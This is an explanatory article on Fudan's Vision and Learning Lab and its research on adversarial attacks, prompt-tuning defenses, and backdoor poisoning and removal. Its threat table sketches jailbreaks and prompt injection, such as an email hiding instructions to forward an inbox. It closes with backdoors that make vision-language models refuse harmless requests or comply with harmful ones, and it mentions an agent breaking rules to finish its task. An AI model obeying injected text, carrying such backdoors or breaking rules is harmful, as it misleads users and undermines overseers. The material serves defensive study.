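# Fudan Vision and Learning Lab: research on adversarial robustness and the safety of large models

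## The laboratory, its people and the threats it studies

The Fudan Vision and Learning Laboratory (FVL) is a research group at Fudan University in Shanghai that works on computer vision, the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with images and video. Its research includes recognizing what a picture shows, following an event through a film clip, and matching a photograph to a sentence. Part of the group also studies how people can deliberately make such systems fail, and how to make such attacks harder. This work is called adversarial robustness, and it now covers chatbots that accept pictures and robots that accept instructions, as well as image classifiers.

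Jiang Yu-Gang, a professor of computer science at Fudan University, founded the Fudan Vision and Learning Laboratory. The laboratory lists large-scale video recognition first among its achievements, followed by video captioning, language-based retrieval and "trustworthy machine learning". Its methods have been used to detect defects on high-speed railways and to search video on phones. The group is large, and had fifteen papers at the vision conference ICCV in 2025 and twenty at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. Adversarial work was only one of the topics it named for the ICCV papers, alongside embodied intelligence, multimodal models, and image and video generation.

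### From video recognition to safety

Jiang received a doctorate from City University of Hong Kong in 2010 and became a professor at Fudan the next year. The best-known product of the early video work is FCVID, the Fudan-Columbia Video Dataset, which Jiang, Wu Zuxuan and colleagues built with Columbia University in the 2010s to train and compare programs that categorize ordinary, unedited clips. It contains about 91,000 web videos, sorted by hand into 239 categories that include social events, objects and scenes. The group's later research on attacks targeted classifiers of this kind. When the Association for Computing Machinery made Jiang a Distinguished Member in December 2025, it still cited large-scale video analysis, not safety.

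Zuxuan Wu continues the lab's video research. According to the homepage *Zuxuan Wu*, Wu is an associate professor and FVL member who received a doctorate from the University of Maryland in 2020 and works on video understanding, video generation and efficient model design. Chen Jingjing, also at Fudan, co-authored several of the group's papers on attacks against video models.

Ma Xingjun is the member whose work centers on safety. He studied at Jilin and Tsinghua universities, then earned his doctorate at the University of Melbourne, where he stayed for two years as a postdoctoral fellow. He was then a lecturer at Deakin University for about a year and a half before joining Fudan, where he is an associate professor. His papers from early 2021 still list Deakin and those he presented that December list Fudan, so he moved in or about 2021. The University of Melbourne's directory entry under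 his English name, *Dr Daniel Ma*, lists him as an honorary fellow.

Ma's collaboration with Fudan predates the move there. In 2020, while Ma was still in Australia, Ma, Chen and Jiang co-authored WildDeepfake, a collection of face-swap videos from the internet. Much of Ma's most influential research comes from the Melbourne and Deakin years, with co-authors there and elsewhere, and it would be wrong to credit it to FVL just because Ma later joined the group.

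Jiang, Ma and Wu also wrote a Chinese textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: Data and Model Security*. The field divides roughly as the title does, into attacks that tamper with a model's training data and attacks on the finished model.

### Jiang as administrator and public voice

Jiang also holds posts outside the laboratory. His staff profile, Fudan University's *姜育刚 JIANG, Yugang*, lists him as a vice president of the university and a member of its Communist Party standing committee since December 2023, and as dean of its College of Intelligent Robotics and Advanced Manufacturing since 2025. He was dean of computer science from 2018 to 2021. According to the university's newspaper of 1 March (Fudan University, 2026), he also heads a "creative research group" of the National Natural Science Foundation of China, directs a Shanghai center for intelligent visual computing and leads a project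 in the national major program on new-generation AI.

On 31 December 2025, *Study Times*, the newspaper of the Communist Party's Central Party School, ran a signed article by Jiang in its science section. The laboratory gives its English title as "Firmly Seize the Initiative in AI Governance". The newspaper is written for party officials rather than engineers, and the title suggests that one side can take the lead in governance. Jiang is also listed last, where the senior author usually appears, on a research survey that calls for international collaboration on AI safety. The two positions are compatible, because a government can want to lead in writing rules that it also wants other countries to share.

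Jiang discusses safety alongside ambitious plans for building robots. Jin (2025), in *Shanghai's Fudan University Sets Up New Embodied AI Institute*, reported his view that factory robots still perform only simple, repetitive tasks, and that complex work will need closer coordination between a robot's body and its decision-making system. Jiang named manufacturing and home care for old people as the main uses. A care robot works within arm's reach of a frail person, which may help explain why the university put "trustworthy" in the new institute's name.

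### The Institute of Trustworthy Embodied AI

Embodied AI means AI that perceives and acts through a physical body, usually a robot. Fudan set up its Institute of Trustworthy Embodied Artificial Intelligence in January 2025 and unveiled it on 31 March. In its newspaper's front-page report, Fudan University (2025) still attached the Chinese for "in preparation" to the institute's name, but described it as a working research body. The institute draws on computer vision, language processing, robotics, control engineering and the ethics of technology.

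It has five research directions, which the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Fudan University invites overseas talent to apply for 2025 research funding* (2025) sets out in some detail:

- Foundation models: general-purpose models for robots that carry over from one task or setting to another.
- Data engine: the collection and merging of training data from many different sources.
- Embodied interaction: behavior, emotion and communication that people find natural.
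- Robot bodies: agile hardware with a sense of touch. English-language notices call this "ontology development", a misleading translation of a Chinese word that here means the physical machine.
- Trustworthy mechanisms: the design of safeguards, their integration into the system and the evaluation of the result.

Only the last of these is safety research in the strict sense. The rest is about making robots more capable, and industry has a direct interest in it. At the launch, the university presented four joint laboratories with companies. China Daily's *Fudan University unveils embodied AI institute* (2025) reports that one of them, with Shanghai Baosight Software, aims to develop robots that can work in the heat of a steel plant.

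The overlap in people between the institute and FVL is well documented. Jiang helped to unveil the institute and explained its program to the press. Fudan University (2025) described three results that teams in the institute had already achieved, two of which were presented by FVL members. Wu presented two datasets, one with fine-grained descriptions of what happens where and when in a video, the other with recordings of complex manipulation tasks. Ma presented OpenTAI, an open platform that gathers datasets, benchmarks and algorithms for trustworthy AI from research institutions in several countries. Qiu Xipeng, a Fudan professor, presented the third result, a multimodal model for robots.

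The link continued into 2026. On 27 January, the institute hosted the unveiling of the Shanghai Key Laboratory of Multimodal Embodied Intelligence and the start of a creative research group project. The Fudan Vision and Learning Laboratory reported the event in its own news. Its 2026 publication list includes SegDiff, a robot manipulation method by Wu, Jiang and colleagues.

The overlap in people does not establish that FVL is part of the institute or that Jiang runs the institute day to day. The front-page report lists Jiang as a vice president among the nine dignitaries who unveiled the institute and names no director. The institute also hires its own faculty. Tong Wu's homepage, *Tong WU 吴桐*, says he came from Stanford to be an assistant professor there. It seems safest to treat FVL and the institute as separate bodies that share several senior people, and to go by the affiliations on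 each paper.

Those affiliations usually include outside partners. Melbourne and Deakin appear often because of Ma's history there. Newer papers often list Shanghai Innovation Institute, which does research and trains doctoral students jointly with universities, and Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research center. A shared byline is good evidence that particular people worked together, but little evidence of who paid for the work or set its direction.

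### A map of the threats

The group's broadest view of the field is a survey, *Safety at Scale* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2025). It was first posted in February 2025, and a journal version came out that September. The latest revision, from April 2026, covers 706 papers. The survey was led by Fudan, which thirteen of its 48 authors gave as their institution. The others came from universities in Australia, Singapore, Hong Kong, Europe, Japan and the United States, and from a few companies, including ByteDance. Jiang, Wu and Qiu are all co-authors.

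The survey sorts the literature by six classes of model:

- Vision foundation models are large image models that other developers adapt to their own tasks.
- Large language models are the text systems behind chatbots.
- Vision-language pre-training models learn from pairs of images and captions. CLIP, which scores how well a caption fits a picture, is the standard case.
- Vision-language models, in the survey's narrower use of the term, take a picture and a question and write an answer. Many researchers use the name more broadly, for any model that processes images and text together, and then CLIP is an early example.
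- Diffusion models make images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step.
- Agents are large models with tools and memory that carry out tasks, such as booking a trip.

Across these classes the survey distinguishes ten kinds of attack. The examples below are simple illustrations.

| Attack | What the attacker does | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Alters an input slightly and on purpose so that the model gets it wrong | A few stickers make a car's camera misread a stop sign |
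| Data poisoning | Slips bad items into the training data | Spammers mark their own mail as "not spam" until the filter learns to agree |
| Backdoor | Plants a hidden behavior that a chosen trigger switches on | A face-recognition lock opens for anyone in a certain pair of glasses |
| Jailbreak | Gets a model to produce content it learned to refuse | A user asks for a poison recipe as a scene in a play |
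| Prompt injection | Hides instructions in material that the model will read | White text in an email tells an assistant to forward the inbox |
| Energy-latency | Makes the model waste time and power | A short question sets off an answer of enormous length |
| Membership inference | Finds out whether a given item was in the training data | An insurer learns that a patient's scan came from a cancer study |
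| Data extraction | Recovers the training data itself | A chatbot recites a stranger's phone number |
| Model extraction | Copies a model by questioning it | A rival trains a cheap imitation on a paid service's answers |
| Agent-specific | Exploits an agent's tools, memory or partners | A false note in an agent's memory sends every later payment to the wrong account |

Almost every row describes a threat that requires an attacker. This focus is natural for security research, but it leaves less room for models that misbehave without being attacked, such as an agent that breaks a rule because the rule prevents it from finishing its task.

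Adversarial examples and backdoors are easy to confuse, but they are introduced at different times. An adversarial example works on a finished model, and the attacker needs only to control the input. An attacker usually plants a backdoor during training, and the model then behaves normally until the trigger appears, so an ordinary accuracy test will not find it. Unlearnable examples use a technique related to data poisoning to protect data. They are training items altered so that models trained on them learn little that is useful. Somebody might alter a portrait in this way before posting it, so that a company that collects faces from the web gains little from the picture.

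### How researchers measure attack and defense

An attack on an image would be trivial if the attacker could replace the whole picture. Researchers therefore set a perturbation budget, written ε, which is the largest change the attacker may make. In the most common version the limit applies to each pixel value separately. If x is the original image and x′ the altered one, then

|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i.

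Pixel values usually run from 0 to 255. With a budget of 8, an attack can change a gray of 120 to any value between 112 and 128, and most people would not notice the change. A result means little without its budget, because a defense that works at 4 may fail at 16.

The attacker's knowledge of the model matters as much. In a white-box attack, the attacker has access to the model's internals and can calculate which small changes to an input will do the most harm. Anyone who downloads an open model can do this. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send queries and look at the replies, as with a photo filter on a website, or prepare the attack on a substitute model. The substitute route depends on transferability, the degree to which an adversarial example made on one model also fools another. For example, a picture altered to fool a free model at home may also get past a shop's commercial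 filter. Companies therefore cannot protect their models by secrecy alone.

The classic defense is adversarial training, which means training a model on adversarial examples so that it learns to resist them. A spam filter that its maker retrains every week on the messages that got through is a homely version. For images, the training solves a problem in two layers:

minimize over θ the average of [ the maximum, over changes δ within the budget ε, of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ].

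Here f_θ is the model with adjustable parameters θ, y is the correct label, and L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The inner step looks for the most damaging change to each training image. The outer step adjusts the model so that even this change does little harm. This takes a lot of computation because the trainer has to repeatedly generate new attacks on every image.

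Cost is one reason why Ma and colleagues list "scalable and effective defense mechanisms" among the open problems. They review defenses only for attacks that have them, so the coverage is uneven. They also ask for more sustainable data handling and more comprehensive safety evaluations. Comprehensive evaluation is difficult because a chatbot can resist one jailbreak and fail against the next, so a test with a single method reveals little about the others. Robots add a further difficulty because their mistakes can break something or hurt someone. A vision-language-action model turns camera images and spoken or written instructions into movements, such as those of an arm putting a cup in the sink. The group has since built benchmarks for such models.

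The choice of measure can change how safe a chatbot appears. The safe rate is the share of a model's responses that a judge, human or automatic, classifies as safe. Worst-case safety is the share of harmful requests on which the model withstands every attack tried. Suppose a tester puts 100 harmful requests to a chatbot in ten disguises each, and every request gets through in exactly one disguise. The safe rate is 90 percent, because 900 of the 1,000 responses are safe, but worst-case safety is zero, because every request got through once. Readers of the safety report on large models that Ma and colleagues issued in January 2026 need to know which measure a given percentage refers to.

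## Adversarial examples in images, video and vision-language models

Researchers usually write the adversarial training objective in a more compact form:

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ].

E stands for the average over all training images x with their labels y, and ‖δ‖ is the size of the largest change to any pixel value.

An attacker needs only the inner part, the search for δ. The usual method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which moves every pixel value a little in the direction that raises the loss, pulls the result back inside the budget, and repeats. PGD-40 repeats this step forty times.

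A four-pixel classifier can illustrate the effect. It multiplies the pixels by +1, −1, +1 and −1, adds the results, and outputs "cat" if the sum is positive and "dog" if it is negative. Pixels of 120, 110, 100 and 108 give a sum of 2, so the output is "cat". An attacker who can change each pixel by at most 1 lowers the first and third and raises the other two. The pixels are now 119, 111, 99 and 109, the sum is −2, and the output is "dog". A common loss for a cat image, ln(1 + e^(−sum)), rises from 0.13 to 2.13. Adversarial training would adjust the model to reduce the loss on the altered image.

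Real images make this easier for the attacker because they contain so many values. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528. If every weight were +1 or −1, changing each value by one level in the worst direction would move the sum by 150,528, while random changes of the same size would typically move it by about 390. The attacker therefore needs to know which way to change each value, and a white-box attacker can calculate this.

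### Video

A black-box attacker has to use the model's outputs to work out the direction in which to change the input, which takes more queries when the input has more values. A video clip often has about a hundred times as many values as a still image. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Video Recognition Models*, Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2019) estimated that existing black-box attacks needed roughly 10,000 queries for the tiny images of the CIFAR-10 dataset and 100,000 for the larger photographs of ImageNet. Attacking video would have taken about a hundred times more queries.

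Their method, V-BAD, first attacks an ordinary image classifier, which the attacker can download, and uses the resulting changes to each frame as a rough estimate of what would fool the video model. It then divides these changes into patches and queries the video model to learn how strongly, and in which direction, to apply each patch, so the attacker estimates one number per patch instead of one per pixel. For a targeted attack, which aims at a particular wrong answer, V-BAD starts from a clip that belongs to the target category and moves it step by step toward the original clip, keeping the model's answer the same throughout.

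Targeted attacks succeeded more than 93 percent of the time and took 34,000 to 84,000 queries on average. Attacking a still image takes about as many, but that is still a lot of queries for one clip, and the attacker must be able to see the model's confidence in its top answer. Linxi Jiang, Shaoxiang Chen and Jiang Yu-Gang worked on this at Fudan, and Ma and James Bailey worked on it at the University of Melbourne.

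Zhipeng Wei, who later took a doctorate at Fudan under Chen Jingjing and Jiang Yu-Gang, worked on reducing the number of queries needed to attack video recognition models. *Heuristic Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Video Recognition Models* (2019) ranks the frames of a clip by their importance to the attack and alters only selected frames and regions. This cut the number of queries for untargeted attacks by more than 28 percent on two datasets.

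### Attacks that transfer

Wei's later work required no queries. In *Cross-Modal Transferable Adversarial Attacks from Images to Videos* (2022), Wei, Chen, Wu and Jiang altered each video frame so that an image model's internal representation of it moved as far as possible from that of the original frame. The altered videos fooled video models that had played no part in creating them 78 percent of the time on average on the Kinetics-400 dataset and 66 percent on UCF-101. The attack transfers because image and video models extract similar low-level features, such as edges and textures.

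Vision transformers cut an image into square patches and calculate how much each patch should influence the others, a step called attention. Wei and colleagues found that attacks transferred better between these models if the attacker ignored the part of the gradient that runs through attention and altered only a random subset of patches at each step. Both changes keep the attack from depending too heavily on the details of one model.

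CLIP made transfer a larger problem because developers build many other systems on it or on similar encoders. An encoder turns an image or a sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and CLIP's two encoders give a picture and its matching caption similar embeddings. An alteration that changes a picture's embedding can therefore affect every system that uses that embedding.

*X-Transfer Attacks* (2025), by Hanxun Huang, Ma and three co-authors, presents universal perturbations, each a single pattern that an attacker can add to any image. The patterns carry over to new data, subject areas, models and tasks. The attacker computes them on substitute models and so avoids sending the suspiciously large number of queries that an attack like V-BAD requires.

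*AnyAttack* (2024), from Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, Fudan and three other institutions, makes targeted attacks, in which an attacker alters a picture of a dog, for example, so that a model describes it as a bus. Earlier targeted attacks needed labeled examples of the target, but this one trains without labels on LAION-400M, a set of about 400 million captioned web images. The altered images worked against five open models (CLIP, BLIP, BLIP2, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4), some of which write free text about a picture. The training takes a lot of computation, but the attacker does it only once.

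### Road signs and medical scans

Two of Ma's earlier studies examined how such attacks would look in practice. An attack on a physical object has to work at different distances and in different light, so it usually needs a large, visible pattern. *Adversarial Camouflage* (2020), by Ranjie Duan, Ma and four others, disguised the pattern as something natural, such as stains on a road sign. In 2021, Duan and a different group of co-authors fooled classifiers with a laser beam.

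The other study, *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2021), covered eye photographs, chest X-rays and images of skin lesions. Medical classifiers were easier to fool than classifiers of everyday photographs. Simple detectors also spotted the attacks easily, scoring above 98 percent on a scale where guessing scores 50.

### Adversarial prompt tuning

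Adversarial training of a model as large as CLIP costs too much for most groups, so Ma's Fudan group left the model unchanged and altered the text it compares with the image. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares its embedding with the embeddings of sentences such as "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a dog", and picks the closest. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because CLIP needs no training specifically on cats and dogs. If an attack has shifted the image's embedding, a defender can try to shift the sentences' embeddings in the same direction.

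Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models*, did this in four steps. Jiaming Zhang, of Beijing Jiaotong University, did the work as an intern at Fudan.

1. Attack every training image once, with ten steps of PGD and a budget of 8 out of 255.
2. Store the embeddings of the attacked images and put the image encoder aside.
3. Replace the words "a photo of a" with 32 adjustable lists of numbers, which need not correspond to any real words.
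4. Adjust these numbers until the text embedding of the correct class lies close to the attacked image's embedding.

In the notation of *NAP-Tuning* (2025), a later method of the same kind, the last step is to maximize s(x_adv, (V, y)) over V. Here x_adv is the attacked image, V is the adjustable part of the prompt, y is the class name and s is the similarity between the image and prompt embeddings. The method saves time by attacking each image once instead of in every round, and by adjusting V instead of all of θ. On a dataset of pet photographs, it took less than a tenth as long as ordinary adversarial training.

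With ViT-B/16, a mid-sized CLIP model, accuracy under a PGD-40 attack with a budget of 16 rose from 6.4 to 37.4 percent on flower photographs and from 6.6 to 19.9 percent on ImageNet. Accuracy on clean images also rose, from 71.4 to 87.6 percent on the flowers and from 66.1 to 69.1 percent on ImageNet, but it fell slightly on food photographs.

Part of that gain in clean accuracy comes from training on labeled flower images. When Zhang and colleagues tuned prompts on clean images only, clean accuracy was slightly higher still, but robustness was much lower. AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks, reduced the tuned prompts' accuracy to below 30 percent on every dataset.

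### Tuning the prompt for each image

A prompt tuned on pictures of flowers is of limited use for satellite pictures, and a zero-shot system may be given either. *TAPT* (test-time adversarial prompt tuning), by Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), therefore tunes the prompt when the system is used. Four of the paper's five authors were at Fudan, and it appeared at the vision conference CVPR in 2025.

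The preparation happens once. The defender tunes one prompt on attacked ImageNet images and another on clean ones. For each prompt, the defender records the mean and variance of the embeddings at every layer of the image encoder. Then, for each new image:

1. TAPT makes 63 random crops and mirror images, which gives 64 views with the original.
2. It keeps the tenth of the views on which CLIP is most confident. A crop that has lost the subject usually drops out here.
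3. It calculates a loss from those views and adjusts the prompt by one step to reduce it. The prompt has a text part and an image part. CLIP itself stays the same.
4. It classifies the image with the adjusted prompt, then resets the prompt.

The loss has three terms:

L_TAPT = L_entropy + α · L_adv + (1 − α) · L_clean.

L_entropy measures how undecided the averaged prediction is. It is 0.69 when the prediction is split evenly between cat and dog, and 0.33 when the split is 90 to 10. L_adv and L_clean measure how far the embeddings of the views are from the two sets of recorded statistics, and α, set to 0.5, balances these two terms. The procedure doesn't need the correct label and adds about 0.17 seconds per image.

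Resetting the prompt is essential. When Wang and colleagues carried it over from image to image without resetting it, accuracy on attacked ImageNet images fell from 49.9 to 0.5 percent, which suggests that errors from those images built up in the prompt.

The paper compares TAPT's clean accuracy with that of fixed adversarial prompts but not with that of undefended CLIP. The table below takes undefended CLIP's clean accuracy from Zhang and colleagues, who used the same CLIP model but tested on a sample of only 1,000 images for ImageNet. The attack is PGD with 100 steps and a budget of 1, so it changes each pixel value by at most one level out of 255.

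| Accuracy (%) | Clean, undefended | Clean, TAPT | Attacked, undefended | Attacked, TAPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 66.1 | 65.8 | 1.4 | 50.0 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 47.8 | 48.3 | 6.0 | 36.2 |
| Pets | 89.1 | 82.5 | 5.0 | 67.5 |
| UCF101 (human actions) | 66.7 | 64.4 | 1.8 | 47.5 |

Clean accuracy seems to fall only slightly, except on pets. Accuracy under attack rises substantially, but the attacks can change each pixel only by the smallest amount a digital image allows, a sixteenth of the limit in the earlier prompt-tuning tests.

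*TAME* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor method, which keeps five prompts and mixes them differently for each image. It also uses 256 views instead of 64, which may account for some of its advantage. The figures below show average accuracy over eleven datasets, again with a budget of 1. DI is an attack that randomly resizes the image while it runs so that the result transfers better to other models, and the paper counts it as black-box.

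| Accuracy under attack (%) | PGD | DI | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended CLIP | 4.5 | 7.1 | 0.1 |
| Fixed adversarial prompt | 22.7 | 27.5 | 17.2 |
| TAPT | 48.1 | 50.1 | 53.8 |
| TAME | 51.6 | 50.9 | 54.1 |

TAME's score under PGD fell from 51.6 percent to 40.6 percent at an attack budget of 2 and to 18.3 percent at a budget of 4. Taking four tuning steps per image instead of one raised the score at a budget of 4 to 28.8 percent.

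### Attackers who know the defense

The standard objection to results like these is that the attacker did not know about the defense. An adaptive attack is designed with full knowledge of the defense in order to get around it. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) re-tested nine defenses from a single conference. Seven relied mainly on making the gradient useless, so PGD failed to find adversarial examples that still existed. New attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one in part. Adversarial training remained effective, and one model trained this way still classified 47 percent of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly at a budget of about 8.

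One of the seven came from Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), whose paper *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* had proposed a way to tell attacked images from normal ones. Ma was then at Melbourne, and the co-authors were from Melbourne, Berkeley, Tsinghua, Michigan and Japan's National Institute of Informatics.

Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) measures how fast a point gains neighbors as one looks further out. On a sheet of paper, doubling the radius takes in four times the area, and ln 4 / ln 2 = 2, the dimension of the sheet. In a room it takes in eight times the volume, which gives 3. For real data the estimate comes from the distances r₁ to r_k between an example and its k nearest neighbors:

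LID = −[ (1/k) · Σ ln(r_i / r_k) ]⁻¹.

Normal images lie close to surfaces of fairly low dimension, because most random arrangements of pixels do not form a recognizable picture. An attack can change every pixel, so it tends to push the image off its surface to a place where its neighbors come from several surfaces, and the LID there should be higher. In the paper's illustration, the LID is 4.36 for an adversarial example and 1.53 for a normal one. A simple classifier that used the LID at each layer of the network generally detected adversarial examples better than earlier detectors did, in tests with five attacks on three datasets.

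The paper also included an adaptive attack that tried to fool the model and lower the LID at the same time, but the attack failed completely. Athalye and colleagues traced the failure to the gradient, which moved an image toward its current neighbors even though those neighbors change as the image moves. They then left the detector out of the calculation and made high-confidence adversarial examples, which push the image well into the wrong class instead of just over the border. With a budget of about 4, the model's accuracy fell to 2 percent, and the detector classified 97 percent of the attacked images as normal, compared with 98 percent of unmodified images.

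The detector therefore failed against an attacker who did not try to evade it. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, found that it was also ineffective against examples made on another model. Ma and colleagues had written that LID was meant to describe adversarial examples and was not a pure defense, and had left attack confidence to future work. The re-test undermines the detector and leaves open whether a high LID is a general property of adversarial examples or a side effect of certain attacks. The same caution applies to the high detection scores on medical scans.

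The newer defenses have not been tested in this way. Zhang and colleagues explicitly assume that the attacker knows nothing of the prompt tuning. They also got their best results by combining the tuning with random rescaling of the image, a defense by Xie and colleagues that Athalye and colleagues had already reduced to zero accuracy. In the TAPT and TAME papers, the attacker has full knowledge of the model but alters the image before the tuning starts, and none of the attacks in the main experiments accounts for the tuning.

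Another warning sign in the averages is that TAPT does better under AutoAttack than under PGD or DI, even though AutoAttack is the strongest of the three against undefended CLIP and against the fixed prompt. Athalye and colleagues list black-box attacks outperforming white-box ones as a symptom of useless gradients. The pattern here is similar, though it does not prove the same fault. A plausible explanation is that AutoAttack fits its changes closely to the model with its original prompt, so they work less well once TAPT changes the prompt. DI may do more damage because its random resizing resembles TAPT's random crops.

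Results for similar defenses are discouraging. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, re-tested a range of image classifiers that adjust themselves during use. None was significantly better than a fixed defense, and some were worse than the model they were protecting. The evidence for CLIP is more mixed. Su and Balogh (2025), in *ATAC*, ran adaptive attacks on their own test-time defense and report that it kept "nontrivial" robustness, more than other test-time defenses did. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) proposes another defense and acknowledges that adaptive attacks may defeat that defense.

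Ma and Jiang know the problem well, having co-written *Imbalanced Gradients* (2024), which studies one way researchers overestimate robustness. An adaptive test of TAPT also looks feasible. Because TAPT takes only one tuning step, an attacker could calculate the gradient through that step and average over the random crops, as Athalye and colleagues did to defeat random rescaling. Until somebody tries this, the 53.8 percent is best read as TAPT's accuracy against attackers who do not know it is in use.

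## Backdoors, unlearnable data and deepfake detection

Unlike the attacks on CLIP, a backdoor usually starts in the training data, and a few altered images are enough to plant one.

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images in ten classes. Suppose an attacker takes 150 pictures of frogs, trucks and other things, puts a small white square in the bottom right corner of each, and labels them all "airplane". A model trained on the whole set learns the ten classes, but also learns that a white square in the corner means "airplane". It labels a photo of a dog correctly until somebody adds the square. In *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, Guo, Pintor and colleagues (2025) tested a corner pattern on the same share of the data, 0.3 percent. The model classified 93 percent of clean images correctly, and the attack success rate, which measures how often adding the pattern produces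 the attacker's chosen label, was 99 percent.

Clean-label backdoor attacks put the trigger only on images that already belong to the target class, so they add no wrong labels that a person might notice, such as a frog labeled "airplane". Ma, Chen and Jiang co-wrote a 2020 paper on such an attack against video models.

### Repairing a trained model

Ma co-wrote two defenses while at Deakin University, both with Yige Li of Xidian University as first author. *Neural Attention Distillation* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) repairs a trained model of doubtful origin in three steps, using clean images equal to 5 percent of the training data.

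1. Copy the model and train the copy a little further on the clean images. This weakens the backdoor without fully removing it. The copy becomes the "teacher".
2. Compute attention maps for both models. "Attention" here means the strength of a network's response at each position in the image: square the outputs of all channels at that position and add them up.
3. Train the original model, the "student", on the same clean images, with a penalty wherever its maps differ from the teacher's.

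The loss is

L_total = L_CE + β · Σ ‖ A_T/‖A_T‖ − A_S/‖A_S‖ ‖,

where L_CE is the ordinary classification loss, A_T and A_S are the teacher's and student's maps, the sum runs over several depths of the network, and β sets the weight of the penalty.

The method reduced the average success rate of six attacks from 99.0 to 7.2 percent, while further training alone reduced it to 37.4 percent. The result slightly overstates the method's effectiveness, because Li and colleagues chose a different β for each attack, and a real defender does not know which attack to expect. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph Distillation*, later found that the method left a "non-negligible" attack success rate.

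### Unlearning the backdoor during training

The second defense doesn't need any clean images. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) trained models on data poisoned by nine attacks and tracked the loss. For six of the attacks, the loss on poisoned images was almost zero after two passes through the data, while the loss on clean images fell slowly. A model needs many examples to learn what a frog looks like, but it can easily learn a backdoor trigger such as a white square.

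If the defender knew which images were poisoned, the remedy would be to minimize

E_clean[L] − E_poisoned[L],

which means learning the clean images and unlearning the poisoned ones. Anti-Backdoor Learning first has to find some of them. For the first 20 of 100 passes it minimizes sign(L − γ) · L for each image, with γ set to 0.5. Above 0.5 this is normal training. Below 0.5 the sign flips, and training pushes the loss back up. Clean images therefore tend to stay near 0.5, while the poisoned ones drop below it. The defense then sets aside the 1 percent of images with the lowest loss, and for the remaining 80 passes it raises the loss on those and lowers it on the rest.

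When a tenth of CIFAR-10 is poisoned, this isolates 500 images and leaves at least 4,500 poisoned ones in the training set. The method still works because all the poisoned images share one trigger and one target class, so breaking the link between trigger and class on the 500 isolated images also breaks it for the others.

| Average over the attacks (%) | Attack success, before | Attack success, after | Clean accuracy, before | Clean accuracy, after |
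|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Attention Distillation, original six attacks | 99.0 | 7.2 | 83.5 | 80.8 |
| Neural Attention Distillation, ten attacks on CIFAR-10 | 97.7 | 20.4 | 83.6 | 80.4 |
| Anti-Backdoor Learning, the same ten attacks | 97.7 | 7.7 | 83.6 | 84.8 |
| Anti-Backdoor Learning, five attacks on road signs | 99.4 | 7.3 | 96.8 | 95.3 |

The defense has some weak spots that don't show up in the averages. One of the ten attacks on CIFAR-10, which combines features of several classes into a trigger, still succeeded 30 percent of the time. On unpoisoned data, the defense lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 1.6 points, depending on the dataset, a small enough loss that a cautious trainer could use it routinely.

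### Attacks that the model learns slowly

The defense depends on the model learning the backdoor first. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a benchmark of backdoor methods, confirmed that this usually happens but found exceptions even for a simple patch trigger.

Guo and colleagues found that the isolation step of Anti-Backdoor Learning caught 95 percent of the poisoned images when 5 percent of CIFAR-10 was poisoned. When 0.3 percent was poisoned, it caught 2 percent of them, or about three out of 150, although the attack worked almost as well as it had at 5 percent.

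An attacker can also add cover samples, which are images that carry the trigger but keep their correct labels. They contradict the poisoned images, so the model learns the backdoor more slowly and learns the clean images first. Against one such attack, the isolation step caught none of the poisoned images at either dose. But cover samples also weaken the attack, which succeeded only 82 percent of the time at the higher dose and 51 percent at the lower one, even with no defense.

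Backdoors with several target classes can also resist defenses. In *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025) used a single white square that makes the model assign each group of classes to a different wrong class. The model has to recognize the real object before it can apply the backdoor, so the backdoor is no longer the easier task. Six defenses, including Anti-Backdoor Learning, cut the success rate of a single-target attack from 97.4 percent to 12 percent or less, but the multi-target versions still succeeded more than 70 percent of the time in half of the settings. However, multi-target backdoors are harder to plant. With 0.2 percent of the data poisoned, the ten-target attack succeeded 44 percent of the time, compared with 88 percent for the single-target attack.

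Anti-Backdoor Learning thus does best against attackers who poison heavily with an obvious trigger, which a careful attacker has little reason to do. Researchers still build on its central idea that models learn backdoors quickly. In *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026), a newer defense based on this idea cuts attack success from 99.99 percent to zero, even when the attacker designs the poisoned images to slow down learning. Guo and colleagues instead combine a check for quickly learned backdoors with one for slowly learned backdoors. Attack success stayed below 2 percent in their main tests, but the defender needs about ten verified clean images per class.

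### Backdoors in vision-language models

These experiments all used image classifiers, where a backdoor can only cause a wrong label. A backdoor can change the output in more ways when the model writes text. *BackdoorVLM* (2025) tests twelve attacks on two open models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, in image captioning and question answering. Three attacks use a text trigger, five use an image trigger and four use both. The attacker has one of five aims: to make the model refuse a harmless request, insert the attacker's text, comply with a harmful request, call one thing by another's name, or misreport what the picture shows.

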